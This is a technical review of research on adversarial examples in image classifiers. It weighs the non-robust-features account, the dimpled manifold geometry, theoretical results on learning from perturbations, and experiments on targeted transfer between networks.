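This argument is about recovering the source network exactly, but the relabeling experiment only requires the new network to agree with the source on many ordinary images. Wallace's clothing images were enough for 91% accuracy on digits even though they could not fully determine the source network. The failure with random noise suggests that the choice of images matters, perhaps because noise doesn't activate the features that distinguish classes.

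Their reply also cites stronger evidence from Nakkiran's attack. The source model's predictions matched the labels of his non-transferring examples almost as often as they matched the labels of ordinary PGD examples, yet new networks trained on the non-transferring examples did not learn to classify ordinary images. If agreement with the source model's predictions were enough for copying, as the distillation objection assumes, networks should have learned equally well from both kinds of example. The feature account does predict the difference.

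The companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that a training set can also pass on a source model's robustness. When they used a robust source model to copy the features, a new network with standard training correctly classified 85.4% of ordinary test images and 48.2% under attack at an L2 budget of 0.25. With a standard source model, the new network classified only 0.8% correctly under attack. Neither new network had adversarial training, but each inherited the kind of features its source model relied on.

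The reply therefore concedes Wallace's main point, that the new network learns the source model's features. The perturbations can pass on these features whether or not they are useful, so only the new network's accuracy on the clean test set shows that they predict the class in ordinary images. If the source model had relied on useless features, the new network would have learned those and done poorly on the clean test set.

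The concession also limits the experiment as evidence about transfer. The new network learned patterns that the source model had already selected and the attack had added to the images, so the experiment alone cannot show that a second network trained on ordinary photographs would learn the same patterns. Evidence for that has to come from attacks that transfer to independently trained networks, and from the finding that networks can also learn from the perturbations that transfer.

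### The dimpled manifold account

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain adversarial examples geometrically. An image with n pixel values is a point in an n-dimensional space, but most points in that space look like noise. Shamir et al. assume that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, k, called the image manifold. In typical systems for compressing images, k is between ten and a hundred times smaller than n.

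In an n-dimensional input space, a decision boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so it extends far beyond the natural images on which people judge its accuracy. The researchers argue that training first pulls the boundary close to the image manifold and then makes small dimples in it, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other, in directions perpendicular to the manifold. They compare the boundary to a thin metal sheet that training bends with many small hammer blows.

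On this account, an attacker can change a network's answer by moving an image a short distance off the manifold and across the nearest dimple. The change would look like noise because it is perpendicular to the directions in which natural images differ. An image of a cat would have to move much farther along the manifold to become an image of a different object.

Shamir and colleagues apply this picture to the shifted-label experiment by considering only the boundary between "cat" and everything else. Suppose that all ordinary images have height zero and the source model's boundary is at height −ε below the cats and +ε above the other images. An attack moves an image by 2ε, so it lowers a cat to −2ε, where the source model calls it a deer, and an attack toward "cat" raises a bird to +2ε. A new network trained on these images then places its boundary at the same distance ε from them.

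| Original image | Height after the attack | New label | Position of the new boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −2ε | Deer | ε above the image, at −ε |
| Bird | +2ε | Cat | ε below the image, at +ε |

The new boundary passes at −ε where the cats are and at +ε where the birds are, just as the old one did, so an ordinary cat at height zero is again on the "cat" side. The new network has recovered the original rule from wrong labels. This explanation does not depend on whether any pattern predicts the class.

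### Problems with the geometric explanation

Shamir and colleagues' explanation predicts higher accuracy than the 2019 experiment found. They say that the new network should recognise cats about as well as the original because the two boundaries are so similar. On CIFAR-10, the original network classified 95.3% of ordinary images correctly, but the shifted-label network classified only 43.7% correctly. The feature account attributes this gap to competition between robust and non-robust features.

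The picture also doesn't explain why the new network should use the height. All perturbed cats have the label "deer" and all perturbed birds have the label "cat", so a vertical wall between the cat region and the bird region would fit the training labels too. A network that learned this wall would misclassify ordinary cats as deer. Shamir and colleagues argue that dimples are easier to learn than walls, which could explain why the network uses the height, but then it should do so for any perturbation that moves an image across the source model's boundary.

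Nakkiran's results contradict this. He described the gradient as having one part along the image manifold, which contains features of the target class, and a random part off the manifold. He designed his attack to use only the off-manifold part. His examples crossed the source model's boundary nearly every time, but the new networks learned the shifted rule, not the original one. He published this two years before the dimpled manifold paper, so he was not responding to it, and he did not measure whether his perturbations left the manifold. Still, the heights in the table apply equally well to his examples and give the wrong prediction.

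A defender could answer that new networks form dimples only in certain directions off the manifold, and that Nakkiran's attack avoids those directions. The defender would then need to explain why different networks use the same directions. Sharing the image manifold is not enough. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so roughly 3,000 directions are perpendicular to a manifold of a few dozen dimensions. If each of two networks used a random one of these directions, the typical cosine of the angle between them would be about 0.02. An attack that moved an image by 2ε along the source model's direction would move it by only about 0.04ε along the receiving model's, far short of the ε needed to cross the receiving model's boundary.

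In Nakkiran's experiment, ordinary PGD examples with an L2 budget of 2.5 transferred with their target class 82.5% of the time, so the directions cannot be random. Shamir and colleagues call transfer between classifiers the main open problem for their model and hope the shared shape of the manifold will help explain it. They also suggest that training tends to reach the same best boundary from any random starting point. This would produce transfer, but they offer it as an intuition and don't test it by comparing networks.

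A more recent geometric hypothesis leaves the same question open. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They estimate that this set has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the corresponding human concept. Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, networks would confidently classify exponentially many inputs as cats that people would not recognise as cats. A set that large could explain why there is a "plane" input close to every dog image, but its size alone does not explain why a second network would also classify that input as a plane, or why training on such inputs would help a new network classify real planes.

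### What would separate geometry from features?

The strongest evidence for the dimpled manifold account comes from splitting PGD perturbations into a part along the estimated image manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough by itself to change the network's prediction. The part along the manifold had little effect, though it was recognisable to people. In an attack that changed the prediction from plane to ship, it coloured the ground blue like the sea.

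This supports their claim that perturbations are mostly perpendicular to the estimated manifold, but it does not show that natural images lack the patterns involved. The researchers note that image compression works largely by removing fine detail. A faint texture that predicts "ship" in real photographs could therefore be missing from the rebuilt images, and the measurement would count it as off the manifold.

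Shamir and colleagues associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features and call the two accounts complementary. However, they describe non-robust features as "non-indicative", while the 2019 definition requires them to predict the class. They also complain that the feature account does not explain what makes one feature more robust than another. It does explain this for linear features, at least. A linear feature is fragile if a permitted change can move it by more than it leans toward the correct class on average.

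Ilyas and colleagues had already criticised an earlier geometric account, Tanay and Griffin's 2016 boundary tilting model, which holds that the boundary lies close to the image manifold because the network has overfitted its training data. They objected that overfitting would not explain why perturbations contain information about the target class that helps to classify new images. The dimpled manifold account partly avoids this objection because it offers its own explanation of the relabeling result. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes both the dimpled manifold and feature accounts, and interprets the relabeling result as evidence that a network can generalize from non-robust features alone.

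The accounts also differ on adversarial training. According to Shamir and colleagues, a robust model learns nearly the same boundary as a standard model, with deeper dimples. On the feature account, the robust model relies on different patterns. Ilyas and colleagues built images to match a robust model's features, and standard training on them produced a partly robust network. This result is hard to explain on the dimpled account, because the deeper dimples would have to come from the images alone, without adversarial examples to push the boundary away.

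A more direct test would check whether the part of an ordinary photograph that lies off the manifold predicts its class. A researcher could rebuild each photograph with an autoencoder, subtract the result from the original and train a new network on the remainders with their correct labels. On remainders from new photographs, this network should score at chance if the remainders are only noise and above chance if they contain non-robust features. If they do contain such features, targeted attacks made against an ordinary network should also push the new network's answers toward the target class. This second check is necessary because autoencoders make mistakes, and a remainder may contain a visible outline of the object that lets the network beat chance without non-robust features.

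One earlier finding favours the feature account on this point. Hendrycks and Gilmer, in work discussed by Engstrom and colleagues, showed that networks can learn to classify images from their high-frequency components alone, meaning the rapid changes in brightness and colour that form fine detail. Autoencoders tend to discard this detail when they compress images, so the patterns they leave out can predict the class. Hendrycks and Gilmer did not compare these patterns with an estimated manifold or show that the patterns cause targeted transfer.

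## How can a small perturbation carry enough information to teach a class?

On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.5 is tiny compared with the image it alters. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a typical image lies about 13.9 from the average image, nearly 28 times the length of the perturbation. Yet networks trained on perturbed images labeled with their target classes learn to classify ordinary photographs. In the simplest model of this, all the perturbations toward a class point in the same direction and add up over the training set, while the original images cancel out because their labels are random.

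### The linear case

Suppose the source model is linear. It scores an image x as w·x, the sum of the pixel values weighted by w, and the sign of the score gives the class, +1 or −1. We measure every image from the average image, so the images have mean zero. Within an L2 budget ε, the attack that most favours the target class t moves the image straight along w:

x′ = x + ε · t · w/|w|

A very simple new learner uses the average of label times image as its weights. Since t² = 1, this average over the relabeled data is

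E[t · x′] = E[t · x] + ε · w/|w|

With random labels, t is independent of x, so the first term is zero and only the source model's direction remains.

In a finite training set, the images do not cancel exactly. With N images of 3,072 values each, what remains of the first term typically has length 0.25 · √(3072/N), while the second term always has length 0.5. The table gives the cosine between the learned weights and w, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

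| Number of images | Length of the leftover term | Cosine with w |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 50,000 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

These numbers are an illustration, not a model of CIFAR-10. In photographs, neighbouring pixels are correlated, which concentrates the leftover term in the directions where images vary most, such as overall brightness. If brightness made up 30% of all variation, the leftover term from 50,000 images would typically shift an ordinary image's score by about 0.26, while the second term would contribute only about 0.13 for an image 0.25 from the source model's boundary. A cosine of 0.99 therefore does not guarantee accurate classification, and a good learner has to give less weight to the directions where images vary most.

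### Shifted labels in the linear case

With two classes, shifting the labels means t = −y, so the images no longer cancel. Let μ = E[y · x], which is half the difference between the two class averages when the classes are equally common, and let u = w/|w|. The learned weights are −μ + εu. On ordinary images, the average of the true label times the new score is

−|μ|² + ε · (u·μ)

u·μ is the average offset of images toward their correct class along the source model's direction. It cannot exceed |μ|, so the expression is positive only if this offset is above zero and smaller than ε. The direction then predicts the class, but an attacker with budget ε can reverse the offset, which makes the direction a useful, non-robust feature by the formal definition. So for this learner, a positive average score with shifted labels implies that the source model's rule was non-robust. Success with random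 labels does not imply this, because a robust w would remain after the averaging equally well.

Plain averaging rarely succeeds with shifted labels, though, because the budget must exceed |μ|. In the earlier two-feature example, |μ| is about 1 and the budget is 0.2, so a learner that only averaged would classify about 16% of clean examples correctly, compared with 91% for the best linear rule. The best rule does better because it favours the faint but consistent signal that the attack adds. If deep networks behave like the linear case, those that do well on the shifted-label set must also favour faint, consistent patterns over visible but variable ones.

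### Useless directions also survive

The random-label derivation does not assume any connection between w and the true classes. If w were a random direction, the new learner would still recover it with a cosine of 0.99, but would classify ordinary images at chance. The perturbations would then be what Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, and the distillation objection in its simplest form is that they would still pass on the source model's rule.

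The derivation therefore explains how a pattern survives the averaging, but not why the pattern should predict anything.

### Networks trained on perpendicular images

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the pixel values and applies a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant γ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the hidden units, in infinitely small steps and for an unlimited time. The most restrictive condition is that the training images are almost perpendicular to one another, so the dot product xₙ·xₖ of any two different images is very small.

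Under these conditions, a theorem that Frei and colleagues published in 2023 gives the trained network's decisions exactly. The network assigns an input z to the class given by the sign of

F(z) = Σ λₙ yₙ (xₙ·z)

where the sum runs over the training images and every λₙ is positive. In effect, the network compares z with each training image and adds up the labels, weighted by similarity. This is a linear rule with w = Σ λₙyₙxₙ. An attack on the boundary toward target class tₙ therefore adds

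ηₙ = ε · tₙ · Σ λₖyₖxₖ / |Σ λₖyₖxₖ|

The perturbation is a weighted sum of all the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. Because the images are nearly perpendicular, they do not cancel one another in the sum. This is what Kumano and colleagues mean when they say that perturbations contain class features.

The formula may also explain why a small step is enough to fool the source model. If N images are perpendicular and have equal length and weight, each lies 1/√N of its length from the boundary. With 1,000 training images, that is about 3%.

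The main theorem describes a new network trained on the perturbed images and their target classes. It decides by the sign of

F′(z) = Σ λ′ₙtₙ(xₙ·z) / Σ λ′ₙ + ε · F(z) / |Σ λₙyₙxₙ|

where the λ′ₙ are the new network's own positive weights. The two terms correspond to those in the linear derivation. The first comes from the images with their apparently wrong labels, and the second is the source model's rule, rescaled. When the second term is larger, the new network gives the same answer as the source model.

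With random labels, the second term outweighs the first for most inputs. If a test image is weakly related to all N training images, which have d values each, the first term is at most of order d/N and the second is of order d/√N. Kumano and colleagues prove that the two networks agree with at least 99.99% probability as N and d grow. The exceptions are inputs that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest. A training image is one such exception, because the new network was trained on nearly the same image with a random label.

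The proof also assumes that the training images' contributions to F(z) do not mostly cancel out. The source model's output for z must therefore clearly favor one class, though not necessarily the correct one.

### Shifted labels and the size of the budget

When the labels are not random, the two terms can grow at the same rate, so the main theorem does not settle the shifted-label case. In an appendix, Kumano and colleagues analyze the two-class version, assuming that every image is the sum of a robust and a non-robust part and that standard networks use only the non-robust part. They conclude that the perturbation term dominates under these assumptions.

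That argument is not independent support for non-robust features because their existence is one of its premises. It also includes no derivation for the claim that the term from the mislabeled images stays small. This claim is questionable because each perturbed image keeps its original non-robust part, which now carries the wrong label and should contribute a term of similar size.

The main theorem's conditions are far from those of real experiments. The theorem requires the training images to be nearly perpendicular to one another, but the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 cannot be, because a space of 3,072 dimensions has only 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions. The perturbed images must also be nearly perpendicular, but their perturbations all lie along the same line, so the perturbation budget has to shrink as the training set grows. For 50,000 images of length 13.9, the budget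 would have to be below about 0.04, less than a tenth of the usual 0.5. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions.

### Perturbations added to pure noise

A photograph of a frog labeled "horse" might have a horse in the background. To exclude such accidental clues, Kumano and colleagues also analyzed perturbations added to random noise. They trained a source model on ordinary data, generated noise images, perturbed each one toward a random target class, and trained a new network only on these perturbed noise images.

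The new network's decision rule again has two terms, one from the noise and one that reproduces the source model's rule. The noise term shrinks quickly because the noise images are independent of one another and of their labels. With enough noise images in a high enough dimension, the new network agrees with the source model on any given input with at least 99.99% probability, and it can classify all of the source model's training images correctly. But the dimension must exceed the square of the number of noise images, so CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions would allow only 55 noise images.

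An experiment on artificial data met the assumptions more closely. The 1,000 original inputs were uniform noise with 10,000 values each, and their labels were random. A network trained on 10,000 other noise images, each perturbed with an L2 budget of 0.78, gave 99% of the original inputs their original labels. Without perturbations, accuracy was about 50%, or chance. The theorem formally requires 100 million dimensions for 10,000 noise images, but the result held with only 10,000 dimensions, so the theorem's conditions are stricter than necessary.

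Several changes weakened the effect:

| Change from the basic setting | Accuracy on the original inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1,000 values per input instead of 10,000 | 80% |
| 100 perturbed noise images instead of 10,000 | 65% |
| Budget of 0.1 instead of 0.78 | 67% |
| 10,000 original inputs instead of 1,000 | 80% |

The last row gives some idea of how much information a perturbation can carry. A single direction in a 10,000-dimensional space encoded the labels of 1,000 inputs almost perfectly, but the labels of 10,000 inputs only partly.

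As in Wallace's example with 32 random points, the new network recovered arbitrary labels that the source model had memorised, so the 99% is not evidence for or against useful features.

For real images, the researchers therefore measured accuracy on the clean test sets. They used a six-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and the much deeper WideResNet for CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, so the scores show how far its predictions hold beyond the cases it proves. The table gives the results for L2 attacks. Chance accuracy is 10% on all three datasets.

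| Dataset and L2 budget | Images, random wrong labels | Images, shifted labels | Noise, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2.0 | 92.9% | 38.4% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2.0 | 54.8% | 25.1% | 30.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 10.2% |

The theorem predicts that networks can learn from perturbed noise. They learned something from it on the two simpler datasets, but nothing measurable on CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the evidence for non-robust features. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise differs too much from natural images for the network to extract patterns that carry over. The perturbation may also have been too small. Relative to the length of the noise, it was about eight times weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

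The theory also covers attacks that change only a few pixels. Each perturbation is then a weighted sum of the training images' values at those pixels. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with at most 150 altered pixels each and random wrong labels reached 54.9% accuracy on clean images. The attack limited how many pixels changed but not how much each changed, so the perturbations may be visible.

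### Wide networks and arbitrary data

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the requirement that training images be perpendicular and instead assumes that the network has very many hidden units.

In such a network, training changes each unit so little that the initial random weights still determine which units respond to a given image. Researchers call this lazy training. For the simplest loss, the output after training for a time T is approximately

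f(z) ≈ (T/N) · Σ yₙ Φ(xₙ, z) (xₙ·z)

With an ordinary ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums, Φ(xₙ, z) is the probability that a randomly initialised unit is active for both xₙ and z. Images xₙ that activate many of the same units as z therefore get more weight.

A single gradient step on training image xₙ then produces a perturbation parallel to

Σ yₖ Φ(xₙ, xₖ) xₖ

plus a remainder left over from the random initial weights. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, but the weights now depend on the image under attack. The main part can grow with the number of pixels and the training time, while the remainder stays almost constant, so the class information becomes clearer in high dimensions.

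The table compares the assumptions of the two theories.

| | Perpendicular-image theory | Wide-network theory |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Nearly perpendicular | Any |
| Attack | On the theoretical decision boundary | One ordinary gradient step |
| Budget | Shrinks as the training set grows | Any |
| Training time | Unlimited | Any |
| Hidden units | Any number | A very large number |
| Classes and layers | Two classes, one hidden layer | Two classes, one hidden layer |

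The required network width grows with the square of the number of pixel values and, for the simplest loss, with the square of the total training time. For CIFAR-10 images, the first factor alone is about 9.4 million.

### When the two classifiers agree

The wide-network theorem concerns one input z at a time. It covers new networks trained on the perturbations alone and new networks trained on perturbed images. In both cases the new network starts from its own random weights, and the main result uses random target labels. Kumano and colleagues define a simplified score for each network that omits the remainders. If both simplified scores are far enough from zero and have the same sign, the source model and the new network agree on z with high probability.

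Longer training, larger budgets and more images reduce how far from zero the scores must be, but only up to a point. More pixels help more consistently, because the scores grow with the number of pixels. When the new network trains on perturbed images instead of perturbations alone, the required distance also grows with the number of pixels, and only more training images can offset that growth. The growth comes from interference by the original images, which also produces the leftover term in the linear case.

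The theorem holds for "any data distribution" in the sense that its proof assumes nothing about the data. It does not guarantee agreement on every distribution, because whether the simplified scores share a sign depends on the images. Kumano and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the signs to match, based on how consistently z resembles the training images of one class. For a leaky ReLU with γ = 0.5, the signs always match if the same label is supported by at least a little over two thirds of the total similarity, measured in absolute value. An image that resembles both classes equally may not meet this condition.

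In the relabeling experiment, it matters that the source model and the new network start from independent weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) studies a related phenomenon called subliminal learning. A teacher network learns MNIST while some of its outputs, the ghost outputs, receive no training of their own. A student network with the same starting weights as the teacher then learns to reproduce only those outputs on random noise, and afterwards it classifies real digits well above chance. The information reaches the student through the teacher's outputs, whereas in the wide-network theorem the inputs carry the information, and a network with different starting weights can use it.

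The approximate formula for f(z) does not depend on the initial weights, so two sufficiently wide networks trained on the same images for the same time would compute nearly the same function. An attack on one should then transfer to the other, with the same target class. It would transfer because the networks share training images and a design, whether or not the patterns involved predict the class of new images.

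### Experiments with narrower networks

Kumano and colleagues tested the wide-network theorem on artificial data and on pairs of classes from MNIST (the digits 1 and 2) and Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts and ankle boots). In one artificial dataset, each input had up to 100 values with a variance of one and a mean of 0.3 times the label. No single value predicts the label well, but the average of 100 values predicts it correctly more than 99% of the time, much like the earlier example of 10,000 weak features.

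New networks trained only on the perturbations from this dataset learned to classify the original inputs. Each perturbation had a length of 0.01 when the inputs had 100 values. Agreement with the source model improved as the researchers added dimensions, as the theorem predicts. About 100 hidden units were enough, far fewer than the proof requires. In the experiments with perturbed inputs, accuracy stayed near 50% when the researchers set the perturbation size to zero, so the networks learned nothing from unperturbed inputs with random labels.

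The results support the theory's predictions about direction better than its predictions about exact size. For most comparisons, the researchers trained with several learning rates and reported the best accuracy and agreement, which makes the match look somewhat closer than it would in a typical run. They also measured the new networks' accuracy on the source model's own training inputs, although they measured agreement between the two networks on separate test data.

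### From shallow to deep networks

Deep networks build complex features over many layers, and attacks probably exploit those features. Kumano and colleagues point out that their wide-network theory covers only low-level features, meaning the training images themselves. For example, the theory cannot describe a perturbation that adds a texture at a different position in each photograph.

Results on universal perturbations show that this omission matters. In the perpendicular-image theory, every perturbation is the same pattern with a plus or minus sign, so it is universal, and the theory predicts that a new network will learn well from it. But Park and colleagues found that deep networks learned far less from universal perturbations than from perturbations made separately for each image. Much of what deep networks learn from relabeled images must therefore depend on how the perturbation varies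 from image to image. The wide-network theory allows some variation through Φ, but only by changing the weights on the same set of training images.

### Is the encoded information non-robust?

Both theories show that a perturbation can encode class information from the source model's training data, but not that this information is both useful and non-robust. Kumano and colleagues state in their paper on perpendicular images that they do not consider whether perturbations are robust or non-robust.

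*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) also addresses this question theoretically, although it does not study relabeled training. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network on structured artificial data containing robust and non-robust features. The paper proves that standard training mainly learns the non-robust feature, and that perturbations opposite to that feature's direction fool the network. Adversarial training strengthens the robust feature and suppresses the non-robust one. If a similar network generated a relabeled set, its perturbations should point along the non-robust feature, and the linear derivation suggests that a new learner could recover that feature. The paper does not prove this last step, and its data contain a non-robust feature by design.

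A fragile pattern can also arise when the data contain only robust features. *Feature Averaging* (2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks on artificial data with several features per class, and shows that gradient descent tends to make each hidden unit learn a weighted average of those features. The average separates the classes, but a small perturbation can reverse the classification, even though the individual features are more robust. A perturbation made from such a network could therefore carry predictive but fragile information that training created by averaging robust features.

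## If features are shared, why does targeted transfer often fail between standard networks?

Two networks of the same design often agree on the target class on CIFAR-10, but that agreement can disappear between different designs trained on ImageNet. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard ResNet-50 with ten steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 16/255. They then tested the resulting images on three newer standard networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B. A transformer splits an image into patches and compares them with one another. All four networks had classified the 500 original images correctly.

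Untargeted attacks made the three receiving networks misclassify 6.2% of the images on average. Targeted attacks made the ResNet-50 output the target class for 99.4% of the images, but never succeeded in 1,500 attempts on the other three networks. Their true success rate on those networks is therefore probably below 0.2%, which is no better than chance.

An attack designed for transfer reached the target class 11.7% of the time with the same source model and budget, so the networks do have something in common. PGD may transfer poorly because it uses its budget on patterns specific to the ResNet-50, or because the receiving models respond to the same patterns but associate them with other classes.

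### Same mistakes and different mistakes

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023) explored the second possibility in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They divided transferred errors by the class the receiving model predicted. When the source model classifies a perturbed image of a dog as a plane, the receiving model makes the same mistake if it predicts "plane" and a different mistake if it predicts "ship". Same mistakes were common, and more frequent between networks with more transfer overall. But different mistakes occurred even between similar networks, at every perturbation size.

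The researchers explain both outcomes by saying that networks share non-robust features but use them differently. Suppose a perturbation adds 3 units of a plane pattern and 2 units of a ship pattern. Network A multiplies the plane pattern by 1 and the ship pattern by 0.5, so "plane" gains 3 points and "ship" gains 1. Network B multiplies the plane pattern by 0.4 and the ship pattern by 1, so "plane" gains 1.2 points and "ship" gains 2. The two networks give different wrong answers even though both respond to both patterns.

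An explanation that allows for both agreement and disagreement risks fitting any result. To test it, Waseda and colleagues perturbed images to push two networks toward different classes at once. They then trained new networks on the perturbed images, labeled with the first network's target class in one training set and the second's in the other. If either set had taught the new networks nothing, that would have counted against the explanation. Networks trained on either set classified ordinary images better than chance, so the same perturbations contained predictive patterns for both classes.

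However, the attack was designed to put both sets of patterns there. The result shows that a perturbation can contain evidence for two classes, but not that this is why networks make different mistakes under ordinary attacks. General damage to the image could cause many of those mistakes by pushing each network toward the classes it usually confuses.

For a stricter test, a researcher could measure how strongly each network responds to various patterns in ordinary photographs, then use the measurements to predict which wrong class the second network will choose. If the predictions were no more accurate than guesses based on the classes that network usually confuses, the explanation would fail. Without such a test, saying that the networks use shared features differently does little more than restate that they disagree.

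### Slightly robust source models

If PGD wastes its budget on patterns specific to the source model, a source with fewer such patterns should produce better targeted attacks. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) compared ten versions of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One was a standard model, and the other nine were adversarially trained with L2 training budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. These training budgets are separate from the budget of the later attack.

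Most of these budgets are extremely small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 change of 0.1, spread evenly, alters each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The later attack could change every value by 16 levels, for an L2 length of up to 24, which is up to 240 times as long as the changes this source model was trained to resist.

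The researchers chose 1,000 images, one from each class, and assigned each a different target class at random. A receiving model that defaulted to one wrong class could therefore match the target for only one of the 1,000 images. The attack took 300 steps and added several refinements to the basic method, such as randomly resizing the image at each step.

They also compared loss functions. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, levels off once the source model is confident in the target class. The logit loss instead rewards a higher raw score for the target class, and this score has no upper limit. The table gives targeted success rates, with averages for eight convolutional receiving models.

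| Loss and receiving model | Standard source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, convolutional networks | 12.8% | 53.5% | 61.2% |
| Cross-entropy, ViT | 0.8% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Cross-entropy, CLIP | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19.9% |
| Logit loss, convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| Logit loss, ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| Logit loss, CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

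Changing only the loss raised the average targeted transfer rate for convolutional networks from 12.8% to 43.2%, so low targeted transfer is partly due to weak attacks. Changing only the source model raised it further, to 53.5%. None of the receiving models in the table had adversarial training, so the same standard networks that resisted one attack predicted the target class under another.

The CLIP result is striking because CLIP learned to match images with captions and was not trained on ImageNet's labels. It classifies an image by choosing the class name that best matches it. A pattern linked to a class only by coincidence in ImageNet's photographs would be unlikely to mislead CLIP toward that class.

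Similarity of design does not explain the rates either. With the logit loss, attacks built with the standard ResNet-50 succeeded 15.3% of the time on ResNet50V2, a revised version of the same design, but 77.9% of the time on DenseNet121, a different convolutional network. With a training budget of 0.1, these rates rose to 64.5% and 84.0%.

The best training budget depends on the receiving model and the attack. With the logit loss, transfer to convolutional networks peaked at about 0.1, while CLIP was easier to fool at 1. With cross-entropy, even the convolutional average was higher at 1 than at 0.1. The results therefore suggest a broad range of useful budgets more than a single best one. All the sources were ResNet-50s, so the range may differ for other designs. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, but the gains were smaller.

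### Why transfer peaks at slight robustness

Springer and colleagues suggest that a highly robust source model doesn't use many of the fragile features that standard networks rely on. An attack on it doesn't change those features, so it affects standard networks less. A standard source model, by contrast, uses fragile features that other networks lack. A slightly robust model would then use more of the features that networks share than either of these models.

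A linear example shows how this could produce a peak. Suppose a standard network recognizes "plane" from three perpendicular patterns, with a weight of 3 on a fragile pattern that no other network uses, 2 on a fragile pattern that all standard networks use, and 0.2 on a visible pattern. Slight adversarial training removes the first pattern, and strong adversarial training removes both fragile patterns. The table gives the cosine between the weights of two separately trained networks, which equals the effect that an L2 attack built on one network has on the other, as a fraction of the largest effect possible for an attack of that size.

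| Source model | Standard receiver | Slightly robust receiver | Highly robust receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Slightly robust | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Highly robust | 0.06 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The slightly robust source transfers best to a standard receiver. The first row shows why two standard networks can share a pattern and still transfer poorly. Each has a cosine of 0.56 with the slightly robust model, but their cosine with each other is the square of that, 0.31, because the patterns unique to each point in unrelated directions. If the first cosine were 0.2, the second would be only 0.04.

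The example assumes that slight training removes the peculiar pattern first. This is plausible if such patterns differ less between classes. A pattern that differs only slightly but very consistently between classes can have a large weight in a standard network and still be removed first. If ordinary photographs contain many such patterns, random starting weights might determine which of them a network learns. But Springer and colleagues did not measure which patterns disappeared, so this remains a hypothesis.

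They tested how widely the networks' internal features agree. They altered one image, within the usual budget of 16/255, until the source model's penultimate layer responded as it did to a second image. They then checked whether a receiving model's penultimate layer responded similarly to the altered image and the second image. The table gives the average cosine similarity between those responses over 9,900 pairs, for four of the twelve receiving models.

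| Receiving model | Standard source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

Agreement rose and fell with the training budget, much as targeted transfer did. The cosines are comparable only within a row, because some networks give fairly similar responses to any two images. CLIP, for instance, has a cosine of 0.529 with the standard source, although targeted attacks from that source almost never fooled it.

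Attacks made on slightly robust sources succeed against every standard network tested, which suggests that these networks do respond to common patterns. Springer and colleagues infer from the low values in the first column that standard networks may have few features in common, or only a few very vulnerable ones. The first inference is too strong, because an attack on a standard source uses whichever patterns most easily change that network's output. A poor result is therefore evidence about the patterns the attack used, rather than about all the patterns the network has. The attack may leave the common patterns mostly untouched.

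### Fragile parts of visible patterns

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, examines what the common patterns are. A non-robust feature could respond to a statistical artifact unrelated to the object, such as a trace of how a website compressed its photographs of planes. Or it could respond to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In the second case, the researchers call the robust and non-robust features entangled. On its own, the nose texture means little to a person, and a small perturbation can imitate it, but it normally appears with a dog.

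The researchers tested for entanglement by training networks on non-robust features and testing them on images built from robust ones. They trained the networks on relabeled adversarial examples, using random target classes for one network and a fixed rearrangement of the classes for another. To build each test image, they altered a randomly chosen image until a robust model's penultimate layer responded as it did to a real test image. They gave the new image the real image's label, which only the robust model's features should indicate.

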